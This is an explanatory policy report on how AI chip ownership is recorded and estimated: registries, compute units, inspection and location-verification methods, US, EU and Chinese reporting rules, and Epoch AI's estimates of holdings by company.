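# Estimating national and corporate AI capability from records of who owns computing power

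## What compute-ownership records are and what they are meant to reveal

A compute-ownership record is any record or estimate of how many AI chips a company or state holds. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. An official version, usually called a chip registry, would list individual chips and their owners, and its keeper would update it after every sale, move or loss. Registries are still mostly proposals, and the records in use today come largely from outside government. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five US companies held over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

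Compute-ownership records have two uses. A government that restricts chip exports can check whether a chip went where its licence allowed. It can also try to estimate what a rival state or company can do with AI now and will be able to do in a year or two. This second use requires a long chain of inference, and it appeals partly because there are few alternatives. Outsiders can test published models, but not models that developers keep private or have not yet built. A large building full of chips is hard to hide, and the speeds of the chips are known.

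### Why AI chips are countable

AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train AI models and to run them once trained (inference). Nvidia's H100, a familiar example, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), frontier projects, which produce the most capable models of their time, need tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

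Developers need so many chips because their demand for compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months over 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase. The compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers covered the gap by spending more and building larger clusters. Inference adds to the demand, since one copy of a large model may run on a few dozen chips but a popular service takes thousands.

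Very few companies can make these chips, so anyone estimating the world total has only a few to track. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the world's supply. Three firms make most of the fast memory the chips use, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls and now uses a separate manufacturing chain. This makes its output harder to observe, but Epoch AI estimates its share at only about 6% of chips in 2025.

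Compute is easier to detect from outside, and easier to measure, than the other inputs to AI. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on both, data and algorithms low for detection and medium for measurement, and talent medium for detection and low for measurement. The reasons are mostly physical. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, so nobody can say for certain who has it. A chip is in one place, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Talent is hard to measure because citation counts and similar scores vary between fields and favour older researchers.

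These ratings are the paper's own judgements of visibility, not importance. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, came out of research that used about as much data and compute as had been available before. A chip count taken the previous year would have given no hint of it.

### The units

A count of chips is misleading because a new chip may do many times the work of an old one, so analysts convert chip counts into computing speed, measured in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip performs each second.

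A chip works faster on less precise numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits in each number doubles the speed. Manufacturers also often quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip part of the work because many of the numbers are zero. For the main version of the H100, Nvidia lists a speed with sparsity of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The speed without sparsity, called the "dense" rating, is half that, or 1,979 trillion, according to a footnote in the datasheet (Nvidia, 2024).

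Two units are based on such ratings. Most analysts of ownership use the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

US export law uses total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is

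TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. The rule takes dense speeds only and, where a chip handles several number lengths, the length that gives the highest result. For the H100:

- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

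The two lines agree because the chip's speed halves when the numbers it processes double in length. Where that holds, TPP and H100e rank chips in the same order, and dividing TPP by about 15,800 gives H100e. The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses TPP. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100e, if they also stay under a limit on memory speed.

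Both units measure speed, but the computation used to train a model is speed multiplied by time. One H100 running at its full dense 8-bit rating performs 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a day. A hundred thousand of them would perform 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a hundred days only if every chip ran at full speed without interruption, which never happens. Epoch AI itself calls H100e an "imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper".

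### Where the proposal came from

The case for monitoring AI's inputs predates the proposals for a registry. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI routinely, as they do inflation or road traffic. One pilot project they suggested was to monitor "the share of key inputs to AI progress that different actors control", meaning talent, data and computational resources, to find out whom governments would need to regulate and where they could intervene. They came closer to estimating capability when they wrote that measuring compute would help a government model the international competition and "identify and develop strategic AI capabilities".

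Their method was to read research papers and work out how much compute each result had taken. They did not propose a list of chips, and they said they did not want privileged access to companies' intellectual property. The method depends on developers publishing enough detail, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues noted that AI companies often leave out the exact amount of compute.

The list of chips came from work on verifying agreements. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system that would let governments check whether companies or other governments were obeying rules on training large models. Chips would log occasional snapshots of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine the logs of a random sample of chips. Inspectors could conclude little from a sample if the inspected party had hidden other chips, so the design needs a "chip owner directory".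 Each chip would get a unique identity, monitors would follow it from the factory to its buyer, and the directory would record every later resale. Shavit thought the total number of chips worldwide would be fairly easy to establish because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently miniaturised chips.

In this design, the directory is used for enforcement. Inspectors assess capability later, by examining what a particular training run produced. Shavit calls total training compute "an indicator for ML models' capabilities", but adds that extrapolations from it "are not yet able to reliably predict" what a model can do in practice.

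Sastry and colleagues made estimation an aim in its own right. Their first suggestion for giving governments a better view of AI is to use public information on compute "to estimate actors' AI capabilities", for states as well as companies, and to forecast which actors will matter in the coming years. They consider public information too coarse to be enough on its own. They separately suggest a chip registry, which they write could give "precise information on the amount of compute possessed by various actors". Because that precision applies only to compute, estimating capability from a registry requires combining the two suggestions. They also warn that regulators can learn only so much about how chips are used from knowing who owns large concentrations of them.

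Later proposals also use these records to track compute rather than to infer AI capabilities, whether or not that limit is deliberate. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a possible US registry, expected it to improve the enforcement of export controls and let the government "identify and monitor the compute capabilities of key organizations". *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments can know when to restrain AI development, recommends mandatory reports of both hardware stockpiles and AI capabilities, so that governments would not have to infer capabilities from the stockpile figures. It also concedes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often miss important capabilities. That weakness in direct measurement is some reason to track hardware as well.

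### Three meanings of capability

"AI capability" can mean the best model that an actor can make. Chip records are best supported as evidence of capability in this sense, because of scaling laws. Under these laws, a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and model size. Performance on a particular task is less regular and can improve suddenly. Owning many chips also does not guarantee that an actor can carry out a large training run, because training requires chips joined by very fast connections. Ten thousand chips spread over fifty sites are much less useful for training than ten thousand in one cluster.

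It can also mean the amount of AI work that an actor can run, such as chatbot conversations or software agents working in parallel. Scattered chips are adequate for this, since inference needs far less traffic between chips than training does. The actor also doesn't need to have trained the model. A state that could not build a frontier model can download an open-weight one, whose parameters are public, and run it on the chips it has. Arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of this capacity, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute capacity, as usually measured, grew 2.6-fold.

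Finally, people use "capability" to mean what AI does for its owner in war, science or the economy. This is usually what a government most wants to know, but chip counts are weakest as evidence of it. Sastry and colleagues expect wider deployment to bring more impact, but they attach many caveats because some uses matter far more than others. They also point out that specialised military systems may need little compute, so a country's most worrying program might not noticeably change its chip total.

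### From a chip count to a forecast

Written out in full, the inference has six stages:

recorded chips → existing chips → chips the actor can use → computing delivered → capability → forecast

Each arrow needs evidence of its own. Recorded and existing chips differ when, say, smugglers move chips that remain on the books under an earlier owner. Between existing and usable chips lies the rental market. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from other companies, so a perfect ownership record would show them with next to nothing; Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* exists as a separate set of estimates for this reason. The next two steps can be put in one line:

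computing delivered = (chips owned − chips rented out + chips rented in) × share of rated speed achieved × time

with all chips in H100e. Suppose a company owns 120,000 H100e, rents out 70,000, rents in 10,000 and gets 40% of the rated speed. It has the working equivalent of 24,000 H100s at full speed, a fifth of what its entry in a flawless registry would suggest. Turning that figure into capability takes a judgement about the company's algorithms, data and staff, and a forecast then takes further assumptions about future chips and future methods.

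An error at any stage carries into the final estimate, and errors compound when the stages are multiplied together. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates a 90% interval of roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If three successive factors were each off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 3.4. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a combined interval of about a factor of two. But the errors are less likely to be independent when the actor under study is trying to conceal both its chips and its use of them.

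Scaling curves are shallow, so misjudging compute by a factor of two changes a model's predicted average error only slightly, but it can matter a good deal for questions about timing. If training compute doubles every six months, as it did in the period that Sastry and colleagues describe, overstating an actor's training compute by a factor of two places that actor six months too far along the trend, and overstating it by a factor of 3.4 places the actor more than ten months too far along.

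## How a chip registry would work and how much of one exists

No government appears to keep a complete registry of AI chips, but partial records exist. Export licences name some foreign buyers, data centres in the EU report their energy use, and Nvidia runs a tracking tool for some of its customers. In December 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill that would require companies to track the AI chips they export. How much such records could reveal about who holds the world's AI chips depends on which stages of a chip's life they cover.

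### From factory to scrap

No single proposal sets out every step of a registry, but together they suggest five kinds of entry:

| Event | Who reports | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Unique identifier, model, rated speed |
| First sale | Chip designer | Buyer and delivery address |
| Transfer | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | New owner and new site |
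| Location check | Inspector, or the chip itself by signed reply | Date, method and result |
| Destruction | Last owner | Date and proof of disposal |

The identifier must be hard to copy. If it were only a serial number on the casing, a smuggler could move the label to a worthless board and leave that board in the rack. A secret key stored inside the chip is safer, because the chip can use it to sign a reply that no other device can produce.

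Convergence Analysis expected registration at manufacture to be the easy part in the United States. Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. That market share leaves out chips that designers keep, and Convergence Analysis notes that most other designers rent out access to their chips instead of selling them. A registry that recorded chips only from their first sale would therefore miss the TPUs that Google makes for its own data centres, which is a serious gap for anyone estimating Google's AI capability.

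After the first sale, a chip may change hands several times. It usually goes to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, then the end user, according to Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* A registry needs a report of each transfer, and reports of transfers between two foreign companies are the hardest to get. US law already makes American organisations report some transfers of military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring the same of two foreign parties. It thought the US government would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to some foreign goods made with US technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused. It expected allies to object.

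CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, was more optimistic about the law. It wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, could use its existing powers to require notice when controlled chips are exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. Even if CNAS is right, someone has to notice missing reports, and Convergence Analysis called BIS "severely underfunded" for that work.

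Entries for destroyed chips matter more as a registry ages. If 5% of the remaining chips in a batch fail or are scrapped each year and no owner reports it, then after four years 81% of the batch remains and the registry overstates it by 23%. But if the registry's keeper accepts an owner's word, a smuggler could declare a chip destroyed and then sell it, leaving the registry with an undercount. The keeper would need some proof, such as the chip's remains or a recycler's certificate that gives its identifier.

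### Checking the list by inspection

Inspectors do not need to see every chip. If a share m of the registered chips is missing, an inspector who picks one entry at random will find that chip in place with probability 1 − m. The chance that n independent picks all find their chips is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of inspections needed:

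| Share missing | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of inspections needed to detect missing chips is roughly three divided by the missing share. For the same missing share, a list of 20 million chips takes about as many inspections as a list of 200,000. But one per cent of 20 million is 200,000 chips, enough for a frontier project, so the keeper of a world registry would want to detect a much smaller missing share than the keeper of one company's list.

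The formula assumes that inspectors choose individual chips at random from the whole list. In practice, they travel to data centres and may want to check many chips on each visit. Checking 30 chips at each of ten data centres makes 300 inspections. But if the missing chips all belong to one of a hundred data centres, inspectors have only about a 10% chance of visiting it, however many chips they check at each site.

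The formula also gives the right answer only if the owner can neither predict which chips inspectors will ask for nor borrow replacements in time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring random or short-notice ones, so an owner could move evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal training, but the sampling argument is sound. More inspections are needed if inspectors can miss substitutes. If they recognise a substitute only half the time, finding a 5% gap takes 119 inspections instead of 59.

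Detecting that chips are missing takes fewer inspections than estimating how many. If 59 inspections find every chip, the keeper can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the listed chips are missing. If 1,000 inspections find 50 chips missing, the likely range for the missing share is about 3.7% to 6.4%. Either result would be far more precise than the sales estimates in use today. However, these inspections cover only chips on the list. To find unregistered chips, the keeper has to start with the factories' production totals or with a building that nobody has declared.

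### Checking location by signal

Inspections are slow and expensive, so most recent work has gone into having chips prove their location remotely. The leading method uses "landmark" servers, computers at places that the verifier knows and trusts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an example from the researcher Erich Grunewald, in which a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark server sends it a signal, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the server times the round trip. Since nothing travels faster than light,

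distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland. The true limit is closer to 1,000 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light.

Congested networks and indirect cable routes delay replies, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. Only a forged reply can make it look nearer. So a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

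CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares this method with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory-management tools and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS and estimates based on the networks that a chip connects to. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. GPS, for example, is easy to fake, and its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also describes signal-timing methods as the most promising.

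To compare the costs of the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, the CSET team simulated more than ten million scenarios. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET describes the overall cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The costs of the system it recommends would include an outside operator and physical inspections to follow up leads, as well as the pings.

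CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, so that BIS could see what works before making any compulsory. But it wants a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to keep a record of where each chip is meant to be and to continue checking even if the chip is resold several times. Otherwise the duty to report would pass to each new buyer, including smugglers. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The central record of chips and their intended locations would be most of a registry.

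CSET supports location verification because it would produce leads and make smuggling harder, but adds that its shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date". One shortcoming is limited precision. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a difference of roughly a third of a millisecond in ping time over fibre. That is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in Shanghai, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and some in the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore. An ownership record has to identify the building, and often the rack, so pings could only supplement reports from owners.

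Pings also do not show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Some chips do not respond because they are in storage, under repair or on a closed network. Suppose an owner has 100,000 registered chips, of which 92,000 respond from the right place and 8,000 do not respond. Export enforcement officials can investigate the 8,000. Someone estimating the owner's computing power can only say that it has between 92,000 and 100,000 of its registered chips, and if some were smuggled, the lack of a response does not show who has them now.

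CSET's cost comparison measures diverted chips found per dollar, which is the right measure for an export-control agency. Estimating holdings accurately, however, requires checking honest and dishonest owners alike, so a modest programme of random inspections may be worth more for that purpose than CSET's simulations suggest.

### What Nvidia and the US government can already see

Nvidia has the nearest thing to a working registry of individual chips. Its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips to rent them out) outside the United States.

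Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. If the true figure is close to 100,000, that is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. Coverage will grow, but Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and has not said what will happen to operators that refuse. The tool relies on signed identity reports, which work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will see the data outside audits.

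BIS works mainly from other evidence, which Feldgoise lists as trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on foreign end users. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, that US authorities have also hidden location trackers in selected shipments under investigation. These methods suit criminal cases, but investigators choose targets they suspect, so the results cannot simply be scaled up to estimate what everyone holds.

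### The cluster reports that the US dropped

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement for domestic computing power. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations, so the threshold is about 50,000 H100 chips at their dense 8-bit rating or about 100,000 at their 16-bit rating.

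Few if any clusters were that large in 2023, so the threshold applied mainly to future ones. It could also miss a very large owner. On the 8-bit reading, a company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s would have had nothing to report, despite holding 400,000 chips. The threshold made sense for assessing the best model a company could train in one place, which was the concern behind the order, but it was much less suitable for estimating how much AI work the company could run across all its clusters.

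In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill now before Congress starts from the opposite end, with chips that leave the country. Its main purpose is to catch smuggling, but a short list of enforcement powers comes close to authorising a registry. In the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an addition to the House defence bill in June, the Secretary of Commerce may:

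- verify the ownership and location of a covered chip that someone has exported or transferred abroad
- "maintain a record" of covered products, with the location and current end user of each
- require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips to supply the information needed for that record

All of these are optional, so a secretary who never opened the list would comply with the law. The record also would not have to contain as much as a full registry, since it must name the end user but need not name the owner. For a chip in a rental data centre, the "end user" would normally be the data centre's operator, and the companies renting time on the chip would not appear. Another IAPS paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks. The record would deal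 with location and part of the user task, but not with use. Licence applications under a November 2026 rule may provide some information about renters. The rule covers large rentals to Chinese-headquartered firms, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

The compulsory part of Huizenga's text is a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on its plans, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. The duty applies when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so as written it would cover chips already installed in foreign data centres only at their next transfer.

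The permitted mechanisms include pings, on-site audits and, for companies headquartered in the United States that keep secure control of their chips, periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. A US hyperscaler could therefore meet the requirement for its foreign data centres largely by vouching for itself. That may be reasonable for export control, where such companies are a low risk, but the record would be least independent for some of the largest owners.

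Congress has loosened the bill in some respects and broadened it in others. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a working text from July, required the mechanisms to verify location and required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved or gone to another user. The June 2026 text provides only that the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks. The 2025 draft let the secretary demand information for the record only from people with a licence or other export authorisation, but the later text extends this power to almost the whole supply chain. That would help track resellers, who are the hardest part of the chain to follow.

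The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include it, despite significant opposition from the tech industry. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote within days. The Senate and the president would then have to approve the bill, as Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) noted on 9 December. If the one-year deadline survives, the tracking requirements would take effect around the end of 2027.

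Busan Ilbo reports that another provision would cap shipments of some less powerful controlled chips to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity of the same chip supplied to customers in the United States. To enforce that cap, officials would have to count US sales of each model. The count would not identify the chips' owners, but outside analysts could check their sales estimates against it.

### Reporting in the EU and China

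The European Union collects more information from ordinary data centres than the United States does, because of its energy policy. Its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that fills in the details require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to an EU database. They report the site's owner, operator and location, its electricity and water use, and general measures of its computing and storage capacity. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only totals.

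An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold equals roughly 400 H100s, less than a hundredth of the threshold in the revoked US order. The reports don't list chips, and a site full of ordinary servers can draw as much power as one full of H100s. They would still help in checking a registry, since a building that used 50 megawatts with only a few hundred declared AI chips would be worth inspecting.

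The EU's AI Act requires records of training computation instead of chip ownership. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computation used in training and notify the European Commission when it passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whether they own the chips or rent them. But developers supply the figure themselves, and it covers training runs, not their capacity to carry out more.

China's industry ministry publishes national totals for computing capacity. These include domestic and imported chips but are not broken down by owner. In 2025 the ministry issued a plan to give computing resources standard identifiers and link public computing centres into a national network, so that spare capacity is easier to find and rent. If the plan works, the Chinese government, but not outsiders, would have an inventory of much of the country's computing power.

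### Which chips each record covers

| Record | What it lists | Chips in the US | Chips made in China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order | Very large clusters | Yes, above the threshold | Only inside a reported cluster | Revoked January 2025 |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Exported chips, with location and end user | No | No, in practice | In a defence bill awaiting votes |
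| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia chips that customers enrol | Optional | No | Over 100,000 chips |
| EU data-centre reports | Energy use and capacity of each site | No | Within site totals, if installed in the EU | In force |
| Chinese ministry figures | National totals | No | Yes, within the total | Published |

Huizenga's text exempts chips in the United States from all its requirements. The largest owners are American and keep much of their computing power at home, so the only official chip-by-chip record close to being required by law would leave out most of what the leading companies have. Nobody could use it to compare Google with Microsoft, or the United States with other countries.

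Chips made in China are missing for a more basic reason. US officials have no practical way to make Huawei report them. Huawei's share of world production is small, but its chips matter a lot, and increasingly, to an estimate of Chinese capability. The rest of China's supply is legal imports, which a US record could cover, and smuggled chips, which the record would show as missing from somewhere else.

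The Chip Security Act record would be most useful for countries that buy American chips and make none of their own, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Even there, a national total would include chips that US companies own and operate locally, so it would overstate the host country's own holdings.

A registry covering both the United States and China would require an agreement between them. Shavit's chip directory was part of a design for checking such agreements, and later treaty proposals are stricter about what states must declare. A draft published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, would require states to move any cluster larger than 16 H100e into declared facilities that monitors can inspect. The first declaration would be the hardest to trust, because each side would register chips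 it had bought or made over many years, some of them in secret, and random inspection of declared chips could not reveal undeclared ones. Monitors would have to compare the declarations with old production records from the chip factories. TSMC has these records for most of the world's chips, but the records for Huawei's current production are in China.

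## How analysts estimate ownership without a registry

Most public estimates of who owns AI chips start from company accounts. Chip designers report revenue every quarter, and their largest customers report capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment. For its Chip Owners data, Epoch AI takes the number of chips sold from its Chip Sales database and divides it among the largest owners. It puts chips it cannot assign to anyone in a category called "Other".

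### From revenue to chips

Google publishes no count of its TPUs. But it buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC, so Google's purchases show up in Broadcom's revenue. Epoch AI's researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, work from that revenue towards a number of chips:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
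|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking | $12.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Part from custom AI chips (about 65–70%) | $8–8.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Part paid by Google | $7–7.5 billion | about $12 billion |
| TPUs delivered | about 2 million | about 2 million |
| Implied average price | about $3,600 | about $6,000 |

For 2024, analysts calculated Google's spending with Broadcom by subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta, the other main customer, had reported spending. They had no such figure for 2025, so they compared three rough methods and settled on $12 billion because the results were similar. The methods used the growth of Google's capital expenditure, Google's estimated share of Broadcom's custom-chip sales, and other analysts' models.

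Turning dollars into chips is harder, because Google and Broadcom keep the price secret. You and colleagues add up what a TPU costs to make (the processor, memory, packaging and remaining parts) and then allow for Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%,

price = production cost ÷ (1 − 0.6),

so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Their median price for the TPUv7 is $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. At the median, $1 billion buys about 83,000 TPUv7s. Each is worth 2.3 H100e, which makes about 190,000 H100e. Across the whole price range, the same billion buys anything from 156,000 to 235,000 H100e.

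Google buys several generations of TPU at very different prices. Epoch AI inferred the mix from launch dates, industry reporting and conversations with experts. It then gave every uncertain input a range and ran the calculation many times, drawing values at random from those ranges. It estimates that Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

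The interval covers only the uncertainties that the researchers thought to include. One research firm estimated the TPUv7's price at $8,000, well below their range. If that firm is right, the same money bought 50% more of these chips than the researchers estimated. The difference would matter little for 2025, when the TPUv7 was only starting production, but a lot for 2026.

Nvidia's accounts are more detailed and can be checked against a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, which implies a price of $25,000 each. You and colleagues split Nvidia's revenue by product and got about $126 billion for the same chips, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. They think an average price near $30,000 and a total of about 4.2 million chips fit better, with rounding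 and sales of other server parts explaining some of the gap. The two revenue figures differ by about a quarter even though this is probably the best-documented AI chip in the world.

To estimate the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, You and colleagues started from data center campuses instead. Two Amazon campuses used by Anthropic held an estimated 1.3 million of the chips in January 2026. The researchers judged that this was about half of all Trainium2s and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about the two campuses' share of the total.

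### From chips to owners

Until recently, custom chips were easy to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon and all TPUs through 2025 to Google. This method no longer works for TPUs in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them to own directly. Epoch AI expects those orders to account for 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production.

Nvidia has many more customers and often reaches them through server manufacturers. It regularly discloses the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its biggest buyers, but the buyers included in that figure change. In mid-2025, "large cloud service providers" made up about 50%, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, the figure of "slightly over 50%" included Meta as well as those four. The figure had barely changed, but the five companies' combined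 share had fallen, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate for that quarter to 53%.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to split the total between companies. Estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, twice Meta's share. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21% and Meta's was about 11%.

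These estimates mostly stop at the beginning of 2025, so Epoch AI checked later shares against capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during 2025, even though Meta was building more for AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on a judgement about Meta's spending, because Meta does not disclose how much it spends on chips.

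A share of revenue also isn't quite a share of chips. Hyperscalers pay an estimated 5% to 10% less than other buyers. If they make up half the market and get 10% off, the chips they receive per dollar, relative to the market average, are

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.06,

so Epoch AI increases their chip counts by a few per cent.

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, discloses much more than the hyperscalers. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the server. In 2025 it reported only power, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the increase by the power needed per chip for the models Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 chips. Including chips awaiting installation, it puts CoreWeave at 852,000 H100e, with an interval of only 811,000 to 866,000. As a check,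 it calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.93 billion at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

That agreement is encouraging, though the rental prices and the share of time rented were also assumptions. It shows how well the method can work when a company publishes its power capacity and does little besides rent out AI chips. Google and Amazon are harder to estimate because their capital expenditure also pays for custom chips and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

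### The totals, and a million chips counted twice

At the end of 2025, Google's roughly 5 million H100e were about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of its findings, gives the five hyperscalers 71% between them, up from 63% in early 2024. On the same total, the other estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
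|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | about 14 million | 71% |
| of which Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else, by subtraction | 3–4 million | about 17% |

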